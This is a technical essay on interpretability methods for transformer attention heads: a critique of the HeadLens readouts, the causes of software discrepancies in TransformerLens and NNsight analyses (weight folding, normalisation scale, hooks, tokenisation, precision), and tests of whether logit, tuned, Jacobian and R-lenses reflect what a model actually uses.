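Che and colleagues argue that HeadLens avoids the imitation problem because its translator learns from the whole attention block. If so, a head that writes little of relevance should produce a weak or incoherent readout, and a strong readout should reflect a causal contribution. The objections below come from analyzing the formulas, not from experiments.

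The translator W_ℓ still learns to imitate the final output, but from the block's output instead of a single head's. If the block's output contains a pattern that usually accompanies the answer "three", W_ℓ can learn to turn that pattern into "three", and will then do the same when a single head writes it. Sharing W_ℓ among 28 heads limits how well it can adapt to any one of them, but training still rewards imitating the final output.

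Normalisation is a more direct problem because, as in the plain logit lens, it can hide how little a weak head writes. Since b_ℓ is the same for every head in the layer, it dominates the readout when a head writes very little. In a toy case with scores for two words, "three" and "the", and with W_ℓ as the identity, the strong head writes (8, 0) and the weak head writes (0.08, 0).

| | Translated vector | After normalisation | Top word |
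| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong head, no bias | (8, 0) | (1.41, 0) | "three" |
| Weak head, no bias | (0.08, 0) | (1.41, 0) | "three" |
| Strong head, bias (1, 2) | (9, 2) | (1.38, 0.31) | "three" |
| Weak head, bias (1, 2) | (1.08, 2) | (0.67, 1.24) | "the" |

The two heads have identical readouts without the bias. Adding the bias makes the weak head's readout clear, but that readout comes from the translator, and every other weak head in the layer would show the same word.

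Translating the 28 heads separately and adding the results also counts the bias 28 times, giving W_ℓ a_ℓ + 28 b_ℓ instead of the block's translated vector, W_ℓ a_ℓ + b_ℓ. The remedy from direct logit attribution would work here too. All 28 heads would share one divisor, taken from the block's full translated vector, and the bias would get a separate line, so a weak head would get a small number.

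How much this matters for Qwen2.5-VL-7B depends on the size of the trained biases, which the paper doesn't report. In its head table, five of the 20 heads have the correct count in their top ten for 10% of images, which looks like a constant readout. If the ten counts are equally common, a list that always contains the same single digit would also score exactly 10%. That digit could come from the shared bias or from the head's own output.

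The same ambiguity affects layer 26, head 8, which the paper calls an existence detector because its readout is "1" whenever the image contains an object. A translator biased towards "1" could also produce this readout. Decoding the head on an empty canvas would help distinguish these explanations.

### LLaVA-1.5-7B

The paper also applies HeadLens, but not the rebuilt Attention Lens, to LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older vision-language model. In Qwen, number words appear strongly in layers 23 to 27, and the correct count is in the top ten for at most 11% of readouts in any layer. In LLaVA, weak number signals are scattered over layers 14 to 31, and the maximum is 1.6%. Che and colleagues suggest that Qwen's architecture supports more efficient counting late in the network, using far more heads.

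Three heads may account for most of Qwen's peak. If the 11% is an average over the 28 heads of layer 26, then heads 24, 25 and 26, at 83%, 92% and 83%, contribute about 9 of the 11 points. The description of Qwen as completely silent before layer 22 is also hard to reconcile with the head table, where layer 20, head 5 has the correct count in its top ten for 34% of images.

The gap between the models may have a simpler cause, since LLaVA counts the dots correctly only 24% of the time and Qwen 76%. A score based on the correct count will be low for a model that usually miscounts, even if the lens decodes its heads perfectly. Scoring each readout against the model's own answer would remove this problem.

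The weak HeadLens readouts in LLaVA don't show that the model lacks counting heads, because patching did identify influential heads, mainly in layers 14 and 22. Patching also showed that in Qwen, the count moves from the image positions to the last position of the prompt at around layers 15 to 22. The researchers didn't find this transfer in LLaVA, and they suspect that its training left the necessary circuitry underdeveloped. A lens that reads the last prompt position would therefore detect less in LLaVA, whatever its heads do at other positions.

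### Experiments that would decide between the lenses

Most of the missing tests are cheap, given that the slower method takes 40 minutes.

- **Shuffled targets.** Pair each image's head outputs with the model's answer to a random other image, and retrain. The agreement that remains shows how much a lens gets from learning which answers are common, or from fitting accidents in the data.
- **Held-out images.** The paper doesn't state that it kept any of the 2,000 polygon images for testing. With 128 inputs per head, a linear map can fit some of those answers by chance. Training on polygons and testing on dots would be a stricter check.
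- **Agreement with patching over all 784 heads.** This would show whether either lens ranks the 43 important heads above the rest, and how many false alarms each produces. Middle-layer heads need separate treatment, because a good lens might still find no number in them.
- **No translator.** Decoding each head with the model's own normalisation and W_U would show what HeadLens's training adds. If heads 24 to 26 of layer 26 stand out anyway, the translator isn't needed to find them.
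- **A scaled or empty head.** Shrinking a head's output a hundredfold before decoding, or replacing it with zeros, would expose the effects of normalisation and the shared bias directly.
- **Repeated training.** Pettyjohn and colleagues trained a full-rank tuned lens on GPT-2 small with three random seeds, and its final-layer KL divergence ranged from 0.039 to 0.049. A similar range for each head lens would show which differences between heads are larger than the noise.
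- **A lens closer to the original.** Training LoRA Lens on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, once on general text and once on the counting images, would show whether the uniform readouts come from the imitation objective or from the narrow data.

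## Why can the same head-level analysis give different results in different software?

Two researchers can apply the same formula to the same head of the same model and get different word lists. This often happens because one library changed the weights on loading and the other didn't, or because the libraries split the prompt into different tokens. Most of these mismatches don't raise an error.

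### Weight processing

`HookedTransformer`, the older loader in TransformerLens, rewrites a model's weights as it loads them. *Further Comments*, a page of the library's documentation, derives these changes. `TransformerBridge` keeps Hugging Face's weights unless the user turns on compatibility mode, which the migration guide for TransformerLens 3 describes as the release's biggest change in behaviour.

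The first step is to fold in the normalisation's learned weight, or gain, γ. Let x̂ be a residual-stream vector that the normalisation has centred and scaled. The normalisation then outputs γ ⊙ x̂ + β, and the next layer multiplies by a matrix W and adds a bias b:

`(γ ⊙ x̂ + β) W + b = x̂ (diag(γ) W) + (βW + b)`

The library stores diag(γ)W as the new matrix and βW + b as the new bias, and drops γ and β from the normalisation. The new form is mathematically equivalent, so the model's predictions don't change. A head's output also stays the same, because its new value matrix includes the gain removed from the normalisation, but the entries of W_U are now different.

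The second step centres the writing weights. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of its input, and in GPT-2 a LayerNorm comes before everything that reads the residual stream. Adding 5 to all 768 entries of a residual stream vector in GPT-2 small therefore has no effect on what follows. As *Further Comments* explains, the library can remove the unused mean from every matrix and bias that writes to the stream. After centring, a head that wrote (4, 2, 0) writes (2, 0, −2).

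Centring doesn't work with RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean. RMSNorm turns (3, 1) into (1.34, 0.45) but leaves the centred version, (1, −1), unchanged. For models that use RMSNorm, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* tells users to switch off the folding of β and the centring that normally accompanies the folding of γ.

The third step centres the unembedding. If ū is the average of all the columns of W_U, the new logit for word v is x̂ · (u_v − ū). Every logit at that position falls by the same amount, x̂ · ū, which doesn't change the softmax output. A logit of 12.3 might become 4.1, but the word's rank and probability stay the same. Gemma 2 is an exception because it passes its logits through a function that limits their size before softmax, and shifting the logits before that function would change the probabilities.

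A fourth default step moves the value biases. GPT-2 adds a constant vector b_V to each head's values. The head's attention weights sum to 1, so this constant comes through the weighted average intact, whatever the prompt. The library collects the constants from all heads and moves them into the layer's output bias:

`new b_O = b_O + Σ_h b_V^h W_O^h`

NNsight and `HookedTransformer` give the same total output for a GPT-2 attention layer but different outputs for its individual heads, because NNsight includes the heads' constants in those outputs and `HookedTransformer` doesn't.

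A small example shows how the top token can change. A model with RMSNorm has a residual stream of two numbers and a final gain of (2, 0.5). One head writes (1, 1.5) to the stream. The columns of W_U for tokens A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so A's logit depends only on the first number and B's only on the second. A script multiplies the head's output directly by W_U.

| Weights | Score for A | Score for B | Top token |
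| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw | 1 | 1.5 | B |
| Gain folded into W_U | 2 | 0.75 | A |

The model applies the gain before it computes logits, so the second row describes the head's contribution correctly, apart from a common divisor. A researcher with raw weights can get the same scores by multiplying the head's output by the gain first.

The compatibility-mode page of the TransformerLens documentation describes attributions from raw weights as wrong, which is true of code that skips the gain. In the *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, the function that looks up a token's direction in W_U has a warning about this. But a logit lens that applies the model's final normalisation before W_U gives the same probabilities with either set of weights.

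Applying the gain by hand requires knowing how the model stores it. Gemma stores the gain minus 1, so a gain of (2, 0.5) appears in the file as (1, −0.5). Multiplying the head's output by the stored numbers would give scores of 1 and −0.75.

Processing also affects the other ways of decoding a head. Folding puts one gain into the value matrix and another into W_U, so it changes any word table computed from the weights alone. A fitted lens needs activations processed in the same way as its training data. For example, centring removes the mean from a head's output, but an Attention Lens matrix trained on uncentred outputs may depend on that mean.

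Averaging all of a GPT-2 model's logits at one position, and all the entries of one residual-stream vector, shows whether its weights have been centred. If they have, both averages are zero, apart from rounding. In `HookedTransformer`, `cfg.normalization_type` is `LNPre` or `RMSPre` if the library has folded the gain and `LN` or `RMS` if it hasn't. On TransformerBridge, the `compatibility_mode` flag alone doesn't show that the weights have been processed, because a user can turn the mode on with `no_processing=True`, which adds the old hook names but leaves the weights raw.

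The usual fix is to call `enable_compatibility_mode()` once, right after loading the model. It changes the weights in place, so recovering the raw weights requires reloading the model. The developers warn against calling it twice, which is easy to do by accident in a notebook.

### Which scale divides the head's output?

Direct logit attribution divides each head's output by the scale of the complete residual stream. Other code divides by the head's own scale, or removes the head and recomputes the scale. To compare these methods, suppose the final residual stream in the toy model is (7, 1), with (1, 1.5) contributed by the head and (6, −0.5) by everything else. The root mean square of (7, 1) is 5, so the model's logits are 14/5 = 2.8 for A and 0.5/5 = 0.1 for B.

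| Method | Head's effect on A | Head's effect on B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No division | 2 | 0.75 |
| Head's own scale (1.27) | 1.57 | 0.59 |
| Full stream's scale (5), held fixed | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Remove the head and recompute the scale | −0.02 | 0.16 |

The first three rows give the same token order, but the last reverses it. Removing the head lowers the scale from 5 to 4.26, which enlarges the contributions from the rest of the model. A's logit therefore stays at about 2.8, even though the head contributed 0.4 to it. The head favours A over B by 0.25 when the scale is held fixed, but favours B by 0.18 in the removal test.

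The example exaggerates the problem because one head wrote a large part of a two-number stream. *Further Comments* recommends treating the scale as a constant in most cases and reconsidering when the circuit under study accounts for a sizable fraction of the stream's length. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* measured the error between the two methods for each head in GPT-2 small and found that it disappeared in a version of the model without LayerNorm. Removing LayerNorm did not improve attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, so other nonlinear parts of the model probably cause most of the approximation's error.

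A researcher can catch many mistakes by adding up the contributions of the embedding, all heads, all feed-forward blocks and all biases, and comparing the total with the model's logit. The attribution step in MURANO, by Bayat Makou and colleagues, holds the scale fixed and reports a completeness error for this check. Dividing each head by its own scale or forgetting the biases will usually make the total wrong, but moving a constant from a head to the layer's bias doesn't change it, so the researcher still has to check where the software counts the value biases.

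In TransformerLens, `apply_ln_to_stack` does the division. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* notes that this function behaves incorrectly on a GPT-2 without LayerNorm until the user also sets `normalization_type` to `None`. Without that setting, the model's predictions can be right while the analysis still applies a normalisation that the model no longer has.

Some architectures need a second scale. OLMo 2 normalises the attention block's output before adding it to the residual stream. If a is the sum of the heads' outputs after the output projection, the update is

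`h′ = h + γ_a ⊙ a / rms(a)`

where γ_a is the gain of this extra normalisation. The head's share is therefore γ_a ⊙ (r_h W_O^h) / rms(a), using the scale of the whole block. Code written for GPT-2 would use r_h W_O^h alone. The usual folding can't absorb γ_a, because the next operation is an addition and not a matrix multiplication. To notice the problem, subtract the residual stream before attention from the residual stream after it, and check whether the heads add up to the difference.

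### Where does the code read the head?

In `HookedTransformer`, `attn.hook_z` holds each head's output before the output projection. In GPT-2 small, this is 12 vectors of 64 numbers at every position. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* uses this hook to switch off single heads. `attn.hook_result` holds each head's output after the projection, as 12 vectors of 768 numbers. Storing these takes 12 times as much memory as storing the block's summed output. The source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026) shows that users can attach a function to this hook only if they have set `use_attn_result`.

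TransformerBridge has a similar switch, but TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `attn.hook_result` as an old name for a hook with a single vector of model dimension per position. A script that needs separate heads should therefore check the shape. The same page gives `hook_resid_mid` and `hook_attn_out` as names for one hook. In `HookedTransformer`, the first is the residual stream after attention and the second is only what attention added, so if a program returns the same values for both, one of them is wrong.

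Compatibility mode also reshapes the vector that enters the output projection, from one row of 768 numbers to 12 rows of 64. Without the reshaping, `z[:, :, 3, :]` fails with an error because the array has too few dimensions. The shorter `z[:, :, 3]` is more dangerous because it runs without an error on both arrays, selecting head 3 from the reshaped one but only the fourth of the 768 numbers from the flat one. On the flat array, an experiment meant to switch off a head would change a single number and probably find no effect.

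Code can also multiply by the wrong slice of W_O without raising an error. Hugging Face stores GPT-2's output projection with the inputs as rows and Llama's with the inputs as columns, so a head's slice is a block of rows in GPT-2 and a block of columns in Llama. The full matrix is square in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, so the wrong block can have the dimensions the code expects. The TransformerLens migration guide gives the dimensions of all four attention matrices as [heads, model, head], but the product r_h W_O^h needs W_O to be [heads, head, model].

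Adding the heads' projected outputs and the layer's bias should reproduce the attention block's output, before any normalisation that follows it. This check catches a head paired with the wrong block of W_O, but not code that splits both the 768 numbers and W_O into the same wrong groups, because any consistent split gives the right total. Recomputing one head's 64 numbers from its attention weights and value vectors can rule out that error.

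Many newer models share keys and values between heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each layer but only eight sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set. Every head still has its own attention weights, output and slice of W_O, so decoding a head's activation works the same way as in models without sharing. Decoding from the weights requires the value matrix that the head uses, which for head 13 is matrix 3, counting both from zero. Replacing a shared value vector affects all four heads that use it, so it can't isolate the effect of one head.

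Finding where a head attends also requires its attention probabilities. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention compute the head's output without ever storing the full table of probabilities, so a hook cannot read them. In nnterp, setting `enable_attention_probs=True` requires the slower "eager" implementation, which does store the table. Dumas lists four architectures, including GPT-OSS, for which this access is still unfinished. The head's output is available with either implementation, but the two round differently, so a comparison should use the same one throughout.

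### The change from tuples to tensors

Until version 4.54 of Hugging Face's Transformers, a Llama or Qwen layer returned a tuple with the residual stream as its first item. Since then it has returned the tensor directly. Dumas reports that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, and that nnterp's loading checks caught the change on the first day.

A common line of code explains why the bugs were silent:

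`h = layer_output[0]`

If `output` is a tuple, `h = output[0]` extracts the whole residual stream, an array with dimensions for prompts, positions and vector entries. If `output` is a tensor, the same line extracts only the first prompt. Suppose the next line is `h[:, -1]`, intended to select the last position of every prompt. In the tensor case, it selects the last vector entry at every position of the first prompt instead, and Python raises no error.

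Interventions can fail in the same way. Code that writes a new value into `layer_output[0]` used to change every prompt in a batch and now changes only the first. The other prompts run without the intervention, which could look like evidence that the activation doesn't matter.

Checking that `h` has three dimensions before using it will detect this problem, and nnterp's `layers_output` avoids it. For an old notebook, the quickest fix is to install the Transformers version its author used.

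### Rounding error or a bug?

TransformerBridge loads models in float32 by default, but many researchers use bfloat16, which halves the memory and keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 64 and 128, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.5 apart. Logits of 100.1 and 100.2 therefore both round to 100, and the order of their tokens in a word list depends on how the sorting function breaks ties. If centring the unembedding had first lowered both logits by 98, to 2.1 and 2.2, they could have remained distinct in bfloat16.

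A model's outputs can even depend on when it is converted to a different numerical precision. In *Logit Divergence Between Models Differently Converted to torch.bfloat16*, Bakshi (2025) loaded one copy of a model directly in bfloat16 and converted another after loading. The two copies gave different intermediate and final outputs, and he didn't know why. One possible explanation is that conversion after loading also rounds constants, such as those used for position encoding, that direct loading keeps in float32. Comparing these constants as well as the weights would test this.

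TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* gives the largest differences that the developers expect between a bridge and the Hugging Face model after one run.

| Setting | Expected largest difference |
| --- | --- |
| float32, eager attention | below 0.00005; suspicious from 0.0001 |
| float32, PyTorch's fast attention | below 0.0005 |
| bfloat16, eager attention | below 0.01 |

The bfloat16 figure can't hold for every model, since two bfloat16 logits near 100 are either equal or at least 0.5 apart.

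A difference of 0.00003 could come from rounding or from a real mistake. The guide's test is to rerun both programs in float64. Float64 rounds about 540 million times more finely than float32, so a difference caused by rounding should shrink to less than a trillionth. A difference caused by a bug, such as a missing bias or a wrong constant, stays near 0.00003 because the bug has the same effect at any precision.

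The result isn't always so clear. Some Hugging Face models convert to float32 inside their normalisation even when the user asks for float64, which can stop the difference from shrinking fully. Weight processing can also cause a difference, because centring the unembedding legitimately changes the raw logits. It is better to switch processing off in both programs for this test, or to compare log-probabilities. Since a small error in one head may barely affect the logits, researchers studying heads should also run the test on the head's output.

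If the test points to a bug, the guide recommends comparing the two programs' activations from the embedding onwards to find where they first differ. It is meant for people who add new architectures, but most of the procedure works for any two libraries. It starts with float32, eager attention, no weight processing and a prompt of one token, then moves to five or ten tokens. The longer prompts are essential for studying heads, because with one token every attention weight is 1, whether or not the code computes attention correctly.

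| What the researcher finds | Likely cause |
| --- | --- |
| Embeddings differ | missing scale factor, for example in Gemma |
| Queries, keys and values match but attention output differs | wrong number of key and value heads, or wrong split into heads |
| Attention falls almost entirely on one position | missing limit on attention scores |
| Queries, keys and values are close but logits differ everywhere | wrong settings for rotary position encoding |
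| Outputs differ only with weight processing on | an error in one processing step, found by switching the steps on one at a time |

Anyone fitting a Jacobian lens also needs to check the gradients. Bergson is a library that computes gradients for individual examples, and its documentation page *Numerical Stability* reports that with some models an example's gradient changes when other examples share its batch. The page attributes this to fast attention code and gives a command that finds the lowest-overhead setting to prevent it. Without that tool, a researcher can compare one prompt's gradient computed alone with the same prompt's gradient computed in a batch.

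### The start-of-text token and the rest of the prompt

Many models use a special token to mark the start of a text. TransformerLens adds one to most prompts by default, even for models trained without it, because attention heads tend to attend to the first position when no other token is relevant. Hugging Face's GPT-2 tokenizer, which NNsight uses, doesn't add one. The same string therefore has one more token in TransformerLens than in NNsight, and every word comes one position later.

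The extra start token can change what a head writes as well as where it writes. A head with no relevant token to attend to can attend to the start token, and it then writes much the same vector for every prompt. If the start token is missing and the prompt begins with "Mary", the head attends to "Mary" instead, and names may appear in its word list even though it has done nothing useful with them.

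Whether TransformerLens adds a beginning-of-sequence token by default depends on the model and the version, and can also depend on the function. TransformerLens' *Releases* record that version 2.9.0 stopped adding the token for the Bloom family. According to the reference page for the TransformerLens bridge, running the model on a string follows the library's default, while `generate` accepts the same option but ignores it and follows the tokenizer. A researcher could therefore generate an answer from one sequence of tokens and study the heads on another. The bridge also removes the end-of-text token that some tokenizers, such as OLMo's, put after the prompt. Code that uses the tokenizer directly keeps that token, so "the last position" refers to a different token in each case.

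Tokens also depend on spaces and capitals, and joining two strings can produce tokens that neither had alone. A researcher who tokenises part of a prompt to locate a word can get the wrong position for this reason, or because the library added a start token to the fragment.

Padding extends the shorter prompts in a batch to the length of the longest. If the padding goes on the right, the last position of a shorter prompt is a padding token. In their GPT-2 example, Bayat Makou and colleagues avoid using that token by finding each prompt's last real token with the attention mask, which marks the real tokens.

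Researchers can prevent most of these errors by tokenising the complete prompt once, printing the tokens with their positions, and giving both programs the token IDs instead of the string. TransformerLens doesn't add a start token to input that is already token IDs.

### Package versions and old notebook state

To repeat an analysis that used "TransformerLens 2", you need to know the exact release. According to the release notes, as copied by the dependency scanner Safety CLI, version 2.2.0 greatly improved accuracy "across the board", and the developers urged everyone to update. Version 2.2.1 then fixed the "attention result projection", which, judging by its name, computes each head's output after W_O. Head-level results from 2.2.0 are therefore worth rerunning.

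TransformerLens also corrected how it handles Llama models. Version 2.8.1 set the right rotary base for Llama 3.1, a constant that affects how queries and keys encode position, and version 2.15.1 fixed Llama's rotary encoding again. Such errors change where heads attend, so they can change a head's word list even when W_O and W_U stay the same. According to the mirrored commit messages, supporting Transformers 5 also required fixing mismatched number formats in TransformerLens's attention code.

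Even when the versions match, state left over from earlier notebook cells can change the results. According to the TransformerLens hook guide, functions that a user manually attaches to hooks stay there until the user removes them, so a cell that switches off head 3 can affect every later run. If a result changes with the order of the cells, it helps to restart the notebook and run it from the top.

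### A sequence of checks

When two programs disagree about a head, these checks go from the cheapest to the most specific.

1. Restart both programs, load the same model revision in float32 with eager attention, and write down the package versions.
2. Feed both the same token numbers for one short prompt.
3. Switch off weight processing in both and compare the final logits. If they differ by 0.0001 or more, repeat the run in float64, and look for the first layer that disagrees if the difference remains.
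4. Compare the head's output before the output projection, then after it. Check the shapes, and check that all heads plus the bias add up to the block's output.
5. Apply the gain, divide by the full stream's scale, and compare the head's contributions to a few chosen tokens. Confirm that all contributions together give the model's logit.
6. Turn weight processing back on if the original analysis used it. Any change in the differences between tokens' scores that appears now comes from the processing or from how the script handles it.
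7. Compare the word lists last, and disregard swaps between tokens whose scores are closer together than the two programs' remaining numerical difference.

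## How can a lens be tested for reporting what the model really uses?

To complete the prompt "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is" with "red", a model presumably works out that the planet is Mars, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. If a lens prints "Mars" at a middle layer, the model may be using information about Mars to reach "red", or the activation may only contain that information. Researchers often judge lenses by how well they predict the final answer, but they need a second test to show that the activation contains the information and a third to show that the model uses it.

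| Claim | Test | How a lens can pass although the model doesn't use what it prints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The lens predicts the model's output | Divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's | It guesses the answer from clues in the activation |
| The activation contains the information | Whether a known intermediate step appears among the top words | The word is only associated with the prompt |
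| The model uses the information | Changing the activation along the lens's direction and measuring the output | The change disturbs something else as well |

In the output test, printing "Mars" counts against a lens because the target is "red".

### Predicting the output

Gurnee and colleagues measured how closely the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses match the model's own next-token distribution. The tuned lens matched best at every depth, as its training objective suggests. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) had the highest KL divergence through most of the network. They regard this as a feature, since they didn't design the J-lens to anticipate the output.

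A lens can score better on this test without using the activation. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix is effectively the identity, and the lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from its constant vector b_ℓ. When they removed b_ℓ, the two lenses' readouts became almost the same. Because b_ℓ doesn't depend on the prompt, a reader can learn from it only which words are common in general.

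In later layers, the tuned lens does respond to the prompt, but it goes straight to the answer. On the Mars prompt it prints "red" from layer 38 onward (the paper's layer numbers seem to be percentages of the model's depth), while the J-lens prints "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it prints fragments such as "vah". "Mars" sometimes appears lower down the tuned lens's list, where predictions of the output rank above it. Gurnee and colleagues chose the prompts in this comparison to illustrate such failures, so the examples don't show how common the failures are.

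Neel Nanda attributes the difference to what each method estimates. A map fitted to the model's later state estimates what the model will probably represent once it has processed the activation, including results that later layers have yet to compute. A Jacobian estimates how the output would change if the model represented the concept very slightly more strongly, by too little to trigger that further processing. Nanda describes the tuned lens as a regression onto the final residual stream. It is actually fitted to the output distribution, but the argument applies to either target.

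A small example makes this concrete. Let m be the strength of "Mars" in an activation, equal to 3 in 1% of texts and 0 in the rest. The later layers pass "Mars" on up to a strength of 1 and turn anything above that into "red":

`final "Mars" = min(m, 1)`

`final "red" = max(0, m − 1)`

| Lens applied to m = 3 | "Mars" | "red" | Top word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear map fitted to the final state | 1 | 2 | "red" |
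| Jacobian averaged over all texts | 2.97 | 0.03 | "Mars" |
| Jacobian from the Mars text alone | 0 | 3 | "red" |

The fitted map reproduces the model's output exactly but hides the intermediate step. The averaged Jacobian shows that step because, in 99% of texts, slightly strengthening "Mars" inside the model would just strengthen "Mars" in the output. The last row shows what goes wrong without the averaging.

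Because of this, a J-lens that predicts the answer badly may still be working as intended. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* compares how high the correct answer ranks in each lens's list. The J-lens ranked it lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. After a refit on 150 sequences, the J-lens ranked the answer below 1,000th place in each of the first seven layers. These results count against using the J-lens to predict GPT-2's output, but they don't test whether it shows intermediate steps.

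### Recovering an unspoken step

For the second claim, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts in which the model must compute a known concept that is neither in the input nor the next word. The sets cover two-step factual questions, questions in other languages, short passages that evoke an unnamed idea, arithmetic with an order of operations, rhyming couplets, and misspelled words. Every intermediate concept is a single token. They picked one position in each prompt and calculated

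`pass@k = share of intermediates that reach the top k words at any layer`

If "Mars" has a best rank of 4, it counts as recovered for k = 5 but not for k = 1. A single score combines the results for different values of k, and it equals 1 for a lens that always ranks the intermediate first.

The J-lens had the highest score on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for factual questions and evoked ideas, and substantial for the other four. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing for evoked ideas and couplets. In those two sets the next token is a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token is unlikely to print the concept. The J-lens beat both alternatives even when fitted on as few as ten prompts.

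Nanda argues that most of the J-lens's advantage comes from including later positions, because single-position versions, which leave those out, only mildly outperform the logit lens on these tests. In his example, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves basketball, Chicago and other facts at "Jordan", before the later words determine which are needed. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after "Jordan" but likely to appear later, so a lens that includes later positions is more likely to show it.

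The scoring may exaggerate this effect. Pass@k counts a hit at any layer, so the logit lens can get full credit from a late layer where its coordinates are right. Nanda notes that Gurnee and colleagues found even the single-position J-lens more readable than the logit lens in earlier layers, an advantage the score mostly doesn't capture.

*R-Lens: Making J-Lens More Faithful on Early Layers* comes closer to measuring whether a lens reports what the model uses, by averaging pass@10 over layers. For the factual and multilingual questions, the test uses only items the model answers correctly, since a model that doesn't know the answer may never compute the intermediate step. The R-lens had no advantage over the J-lens on the smallest models, but on larger models it had an advantage that grew with size. For a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed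 "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens showed it at layer 14.

When "Japan" appears in a lens's output at an early layer, though, the reason is unclear. The model may have started working on the question, or the vector for "sushi" may simply resemble the one for "Japan". The same post uses linear probes, simple classifiers trained to tell apart ten concepts in a category. It treats the earliest layer at which they reach 99% accuracy as a rough limit on how early a lens could succeed. For landmarks, the R-lens succeeded at an earlier layer than this. Probes can't show whether the model has begun to use the information, only that it is available.

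Pass@k also rewards hits without penalising irrelevant words. A lens that printed all the planets for every astronomy question would always recover "Mars". Nanda expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and produce various false positives, because averaging over ordinary text is a crude way to find the model's directions. He therefore considers the lens more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. One way to measure false positives would be to run the lens on questions about the third planet from the Sun and count how often "Mars" still appears.

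A word's absence from the lens's output is also weak evidence that the model lacks the information. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for properties such as tense and removed the part of each probe that overlapped with the J-lens's directions. A past-tense sentence raised the tense probe's reading by about six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the lens's list. The model's later words can depend on such a property even if it never appears in the lens's output.

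Researchers can check this more directly on small synthetic tasks, where they know every hidden variable. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* compares the J-lens's directions with those from which each variable can be decoded, while varying how strong the variables are and how consistent they are over time and across contexts. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, theoretical work has found that the lens favours directions whose effects grow through the layers and stay consistent across positions and contexts. The lens may therefore miss a variable that the model uses differently on different prompts.

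### Changing the activation

Causal basis extraction is the test from the tuned lens paper. It searches for the direction in a layer whose removal changes the lens's output most, then for the next such direction at right angles to the first, and so on. Removing a direction means setting the activation's component along it to its average. When the researchers removed the same directions from the model, those that affected the lens's output generally affected the model's output too.

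This is evidence that the tuned lens relies on some of the same information as the model, but a lens that prints the final answer and omits the intermediate steps can also pass the test. If the direction for "Mars" makes the lens print "red" and also helps the model compute "red", removing that direction will affect both the lens and the model, even though the lens never prints "Mars".

Gurnee and colleagues tested the direction for the intermediate word itself. If v is a lens's direction for "Mars", they replaced the activation h with

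`h − (h · v / ‖v‖²) v`

which leaves nothing along v, and measured how far the model's output moved. On the two-step questions, removing J-lens directions caused about twice the KL divergence of removing logit-lens or tuned-lens directions.

Anyone repeating this must decide at which positions to remove the direction. The paper's text describes removing it only at the readout position, while a figure caption describes removing it at all positions or, for couplets, at all positions except the target. The choice matters because the model may already have copied "Mars" to another position. Removing the direction at only one position could then have no effect, even though the model uses the concept.

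The R-lens post tests removal at only one position, the second-to-last token of the prompt, on 30 two-step questions. It samples eight answers to each question before and after the removal. In nearly every model, removing R-lens directions reduced accuracy more than removing J-lens or logit-lens directions. The exceptions were two smaller mixture-of-experts models when the removal covered only the first half of the layers.

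A swap is a more specific test than a removal because it should produce a particular new answer. Gurnee and colleagues exchanged an activation's coordinates along two J-lens directions, such as those for two countries, and left the component orthogonal to both unchanged. The model gave the new country's answer in 42 of 48 swaps in questions about countries. Swaps for months worked partially, swaps for animals rarely worked, and none of the 48 swaps for relations between numbers worked at normal strength. In many failed swaps, the new answer still moved up the ranking, and doubling the strength often brought it to the top. A failed swap can therefore mean the direction was only partly right.

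A simpler possible explanation for a successful swap is that the directions for "France" and "Paris" are so similar that changing one partly changes the other. The swap would then edit the answer, not an intermediate step. Nanda rejects this explanation for the Claude results because, in the middle layers, swapping the intermediate word worked better than swapping the answer. He also expects errors in a lens direction to matter more in interventions than in readouts. Removing an imprecise direction leaves part of the concept behind, and adding one also adds the error.

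Removal tests need a control for size, because removing more of an activation usually changes the output more. Gurnee and colleagues used one in an experiment with 63 sentences that imply a concept without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the J-lens direction for "France" in the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the country, but made it wrongly say "France" about five times as often when asked for a different one. An equally large change along the direction for another country had a significantly smaller effect.

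The model evidently needs this early representation for only one of the two tasks, even though the sentence is the same in both. An intervention therefore shows whether the model uses a concept for one question, and the result may not apply to another question about the same text.

### When later layers cancel or replace a head's work

Decoding one head carries an additional risk because direct logit attribution treats the head's output as if it reached the end of the model intact, although later layers can change it.

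Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a head for which this is badly wrong. They studied GELU-4L, a model with four layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers, and measured how much of a head's output b remains in a later residual stream a:

`projection ratio = (a · b) / ‖b‖²`

The ratio is 1 if all of the head's output remains and 0 if none does. For head 2 in layer 0, the ratio stayed near 1 until the attention block of layer 2, where it fell to 0.12. Six of that block's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed about 91% of the layer-0 head's output. When the researchers subtracted that output from the input to the six heads' values, the ratio stayed at 0.91. The six heads were therefore responding to the layer-0 head's output rather than writing the opposite vector by coincidence.

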